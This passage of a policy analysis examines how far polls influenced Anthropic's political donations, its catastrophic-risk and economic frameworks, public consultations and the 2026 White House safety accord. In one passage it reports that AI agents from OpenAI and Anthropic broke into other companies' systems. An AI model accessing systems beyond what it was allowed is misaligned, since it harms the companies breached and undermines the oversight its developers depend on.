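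The mismatch in subject is more serious. Public First Action wanted transparency from the companies building the most powerful models, a strong federal framework, export controls on chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Quinnipiac's release contains no question about weapons, cyberattacks or chips. The poll introduced AI as technology for tasks such as creating text and images, then asked about chatbots, daily life, education and medicine before regulation. A parent who said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI could easily have been thinking about homework.

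Even the result closest to Anthropic's agenda matches it only loosely. In the same poll, 73% said businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about "their use of AI". That criticism would apply to a bank that hides its use of AI to screen loan applications, whereas Anthropic wanted developers to disclose how they manage the risks of their models.

Anthropic could have quoted polls that were more relevant than Quinnipiac's because they mentioned biological weapons. One was the SB 1047 poll that the AI Policy Institute wrote with Dean Ball. But the institute campaigns for regulation, so opponents could have dismissed its figures more easily than those of Quinnipiac, a more neutral pollster.

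Anthropic's main stated reasons for the donation were the speed of AI progress and the "vast resources" going to political groups on the other side, rather than the poll. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* describes one such group, Leading the Future, which had raised more than $125 million from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Rivals' political spending is a documented reason for the donation, while the 69% figure counts as advocacy use on the scale of influence applied to lawmakers.

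Public First Action also appeals to public opinion. When it announced on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, its co-founder Brad Carson said that "voters are firmly pro-safeguards" and that politicians now ran a greater risk by ignoring them (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*).

Three weeks later, Anthropic gave the group another $20 million (Anthropic, 2026). This time it cited no poll, although Quinnipiac's higher figure was available. Instead, it pointed to the thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, and described the donation as one way to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate".

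Anthropic's two arguments are compatible, because most people favour more regulation but few treat AI as a top issue. Anthropic cited existing public support in February, and by July it was paying partly to make people give the issue more weight. If AI later ranks higher among political issues, campaign spending will be one possible cause, alongside news and experience. Anthropic says neither donation may be used to influence the election of any candidate, although Public First Action has ties to three political action committees that can back candidates.

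### A survey and two policy frameworks

Anthropic also commissions polling. In June 2026, it published the first Public Record, a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, and wrote that it had recently announced policy frameworks "relevant to these findings". One covers catastrophic risks and the other covers jobs. Quartz (2026) reported the release of the catastrophic-risk framework on 10 June, two days before Anthropic published the survey results.

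The order of publication doesn't rule out the poll's influence. YouGov finished the interviews in December 2025, so Anthropic could have studied the answers for months while it drafted the frameworks. But "relevant to" is a weaker claim than "based on", and the contents are a better test of influence than the publication dates.

| Answers in the Public Record | Closest proposal in the two frameworks |
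|---|---|
| 64% worried about job loss | The whole Economic Policy Framework |
| 56% worried about cognitive dependency | No section on it |
| 52% worried about misinformation | No section on it; one line on content provenance, under cyber defence |
| 56% wanted government action on privacy | Not among the four risks that developers would have to address |
| 52% wanted government action on child safety | Left to the states |
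| 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three measures | Following the federal rules would not shield a company from state liability law |
| 29% put independent watchdogs with real power among their top three | Compulsory outside evaluation, and a way for government to block or deter dangerous releases |

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) asks for rules on four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It chose them because, in its view, the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. It cites no poll. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the proposals, Anthropic says states should remain free to regulate subjects such as child safety and consumer protection. The framework therefore leaves out two of the public's priorities, though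 Anthropic doesn't oppose action on them.

The four risks follow Anthropic's earlier positions much more closely than they follow the survey. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* (2024) focused on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), published nearly four months before YouGov began interviewing, proposed requiring developers to plan for harm from those weapons and from "misaligned model autonomy". Anthropic had mostly settled the list before anyone answered the survey, so the survey can't have been its source.

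The proposed remedy did change. In 2025 Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, and by June 2026 it also wanted independent testing and government power over releases. The survey came between the two, so it could have encouraged the change. But Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gives a different reason in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the frameworks. He argues that the risks have become real, and his main example is the hacking ability of Mythos Preview.

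Amodei writes in his essay that a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI has helped make policymakers unusually willing to act. On this account, Anthropic based its requests on the models' abilities, and the public mood made it a good time to ask. Amodei also thanks Carson for comments on a draft, so the campaign group that Anthropic funds had a chance to influence the essay, though the essay includes no polls.

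Amodei thinks people worry about AI because they correctly see that the risks are real, and he rejects the view, popular in the industry, that AI only needs "better marketing". Anthropic's survey supports him better on jobs than on catastrophe, since fewer than half of respondents worried about AI "going rogue". The checklist format may partly explain that result, but it is still weak support for the idea that the public already shares Anthropic's view of which risks matter most.

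The Economic Policy Framework fits the survey better, since job loss was the most common fear. It proposes responses for three levels of unemployment (Anthropic, 2026). At around 5%, these include wage insurance and training grants. At around 10%, the priority would be longer unemployment benefits. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the country might need new taxes and a basic income. The footnotes cite economists and official statistics, but no opinion surveys.

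Many of these ideas also predate the survey. On 14 October 2025, just over two weeks before the interviews began, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) set out nine categories of ideas from economists and policy experts. They included training grants, tax incentives for keeping workers, and public funds with stakes in AI. At the time, Anthropic said these were not necessarily its own positions. Eight months later it recommended the first two and said the third might become necessary. Learning that 64% of Americans feared job loss may have made that step easier, but Anthropic credits research in the documents.

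Anthropic also backed its economic proposals by promising $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for a fellowship programme. The frameworks contain no comparable announcement about cognitive dependency, the second most common fear. One reason may be that economists have studied job loss for decades and can suggest remedies, while there is no obvious law to propose against people losing the ability to think for themselves.

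The company has continued to publish surveys with its policy research. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) mentions a survey of nearly 11,000 people, released in September alongside three scenarios for the economy.

### Who decides once the public has answered

Critics of company consultations object that the people consulted have no say in what happens next. In *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other experts about public participation in commercial AI labs. They found that the labs' approach was piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs. The interviewees described participation as expensive and said companies had no incentive to be open about it.

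That study predates the Public Record and covers much more than surveys, but part of the criticism applies. Anthropic chose the questions and decides what to do with the answers. The respondents would probably see this as a problem too, since only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

Anthropic accepts that AI companies should not set AI's direction alone, and argues that measuring people's hopes and fears helps companies address them. It has also promised to discuss its economic proposals directly with workers and unions. A stronger answer to the critics is that the Advanced AI Framework would give an elected government power over Anthropic's products, which no survey could do. However, Anthropic chose the risks to which that power would apply.

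Other consultations have led to specific changes. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public input on how AI should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), it reported asking more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should respond to difficult requests. They largely agreed with the company's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, and OpenAI changed some of the rules they disagreed with. Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, in which about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for a chatbot. Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights to those it used to train Claude 3.

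These effects are better documented than any the Public Record has had, and they are evidence that consultation can change something. The questions were much narrower, though, and let participants influence how a chatbot answers but not whether a company builds a more powerful one.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute had also polled 2,000 American adults, and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That total combines people who might accept the technology one day with people who never would.

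The statement gives public opinion a kind of veto that the company consultations did not. It doesn't specify what would count as buy-in, and the answer could depend on the questionnaire. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative respondents were offered. A company that wanted to claim public consent could choose a question that favored that result.

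### Power bills, children and catastrophe

If companies followed the polls, we might expect their firmest promises to address familiar worries. Electricity is one of the clearest examples. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 65% of Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete* (2026). Amodei writes that AI companies should absorb any increases in electricity rates and that Anthropic has pledged to do so.

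Amodei, who cites no poll, doubts that power bills are the real reason for hostility to data centres. He sees it as mostly an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that AI guardrails reduced support for a local ban, which fits part of his explanation but can't show that the anxiety is economic. If Amodei is right, paying the bills will not end the opposition.

The White House has faced the same backlash and has a more obvious electoral motive for responding. In The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Reuters reports that President Trump was asked on 29 September whether his support for data centres could hurt Republicans in the November elections. He said the companies would make "massive contributions to communities", but gave no amount.

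Companies have had more immediate reasons than polls to act on child safety. In October 2025, the companion-chatbot service Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. It cited news reports and questions from regulators, and it was also facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users. Parents' worries probably influenced the regulators and reporters, so public concern may have mattered indirectly.

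Anthropic made its first formal commitments on catastrophic risk in September 2023, before most of the polls discussed here, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing those risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version. The company says it updates the policy as it learns more about AI's capabilities and risks and as safety techniques improve.

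California's SB 53 then made part of this work compulsory by requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2026. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. Polls could have contributed to the compliance document only by helping SB 53 to pass, and the legislative record contains little evidence that they did.

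Safety incidents are the best documented cause of AI companies' newest promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

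The text closely matches problems that had already occurred. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and the signatories promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Those incidents were enough to suggest the clause without a survey.

The Straits Times also reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken between 17 and 20 September. 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The newspaper gives the poll as background and doesn't attribute the accord to it. The accord addresses the first concern with audits but, in Basu's summary, its terms were to "press ahead" while companies police themselves. If the signatories were following public opinion, they didn't follow it on slowing AI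 development.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that safety "is how trust is earned". Companies can learn that people distrust them from polls, but also from lawsuits, protests and senators, so we can't tell from these remarks about public trust which of these, if any, prompted them.

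The signatories also disagreed with the administration about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which, as Basu notes, allows for tougher federal regulation.
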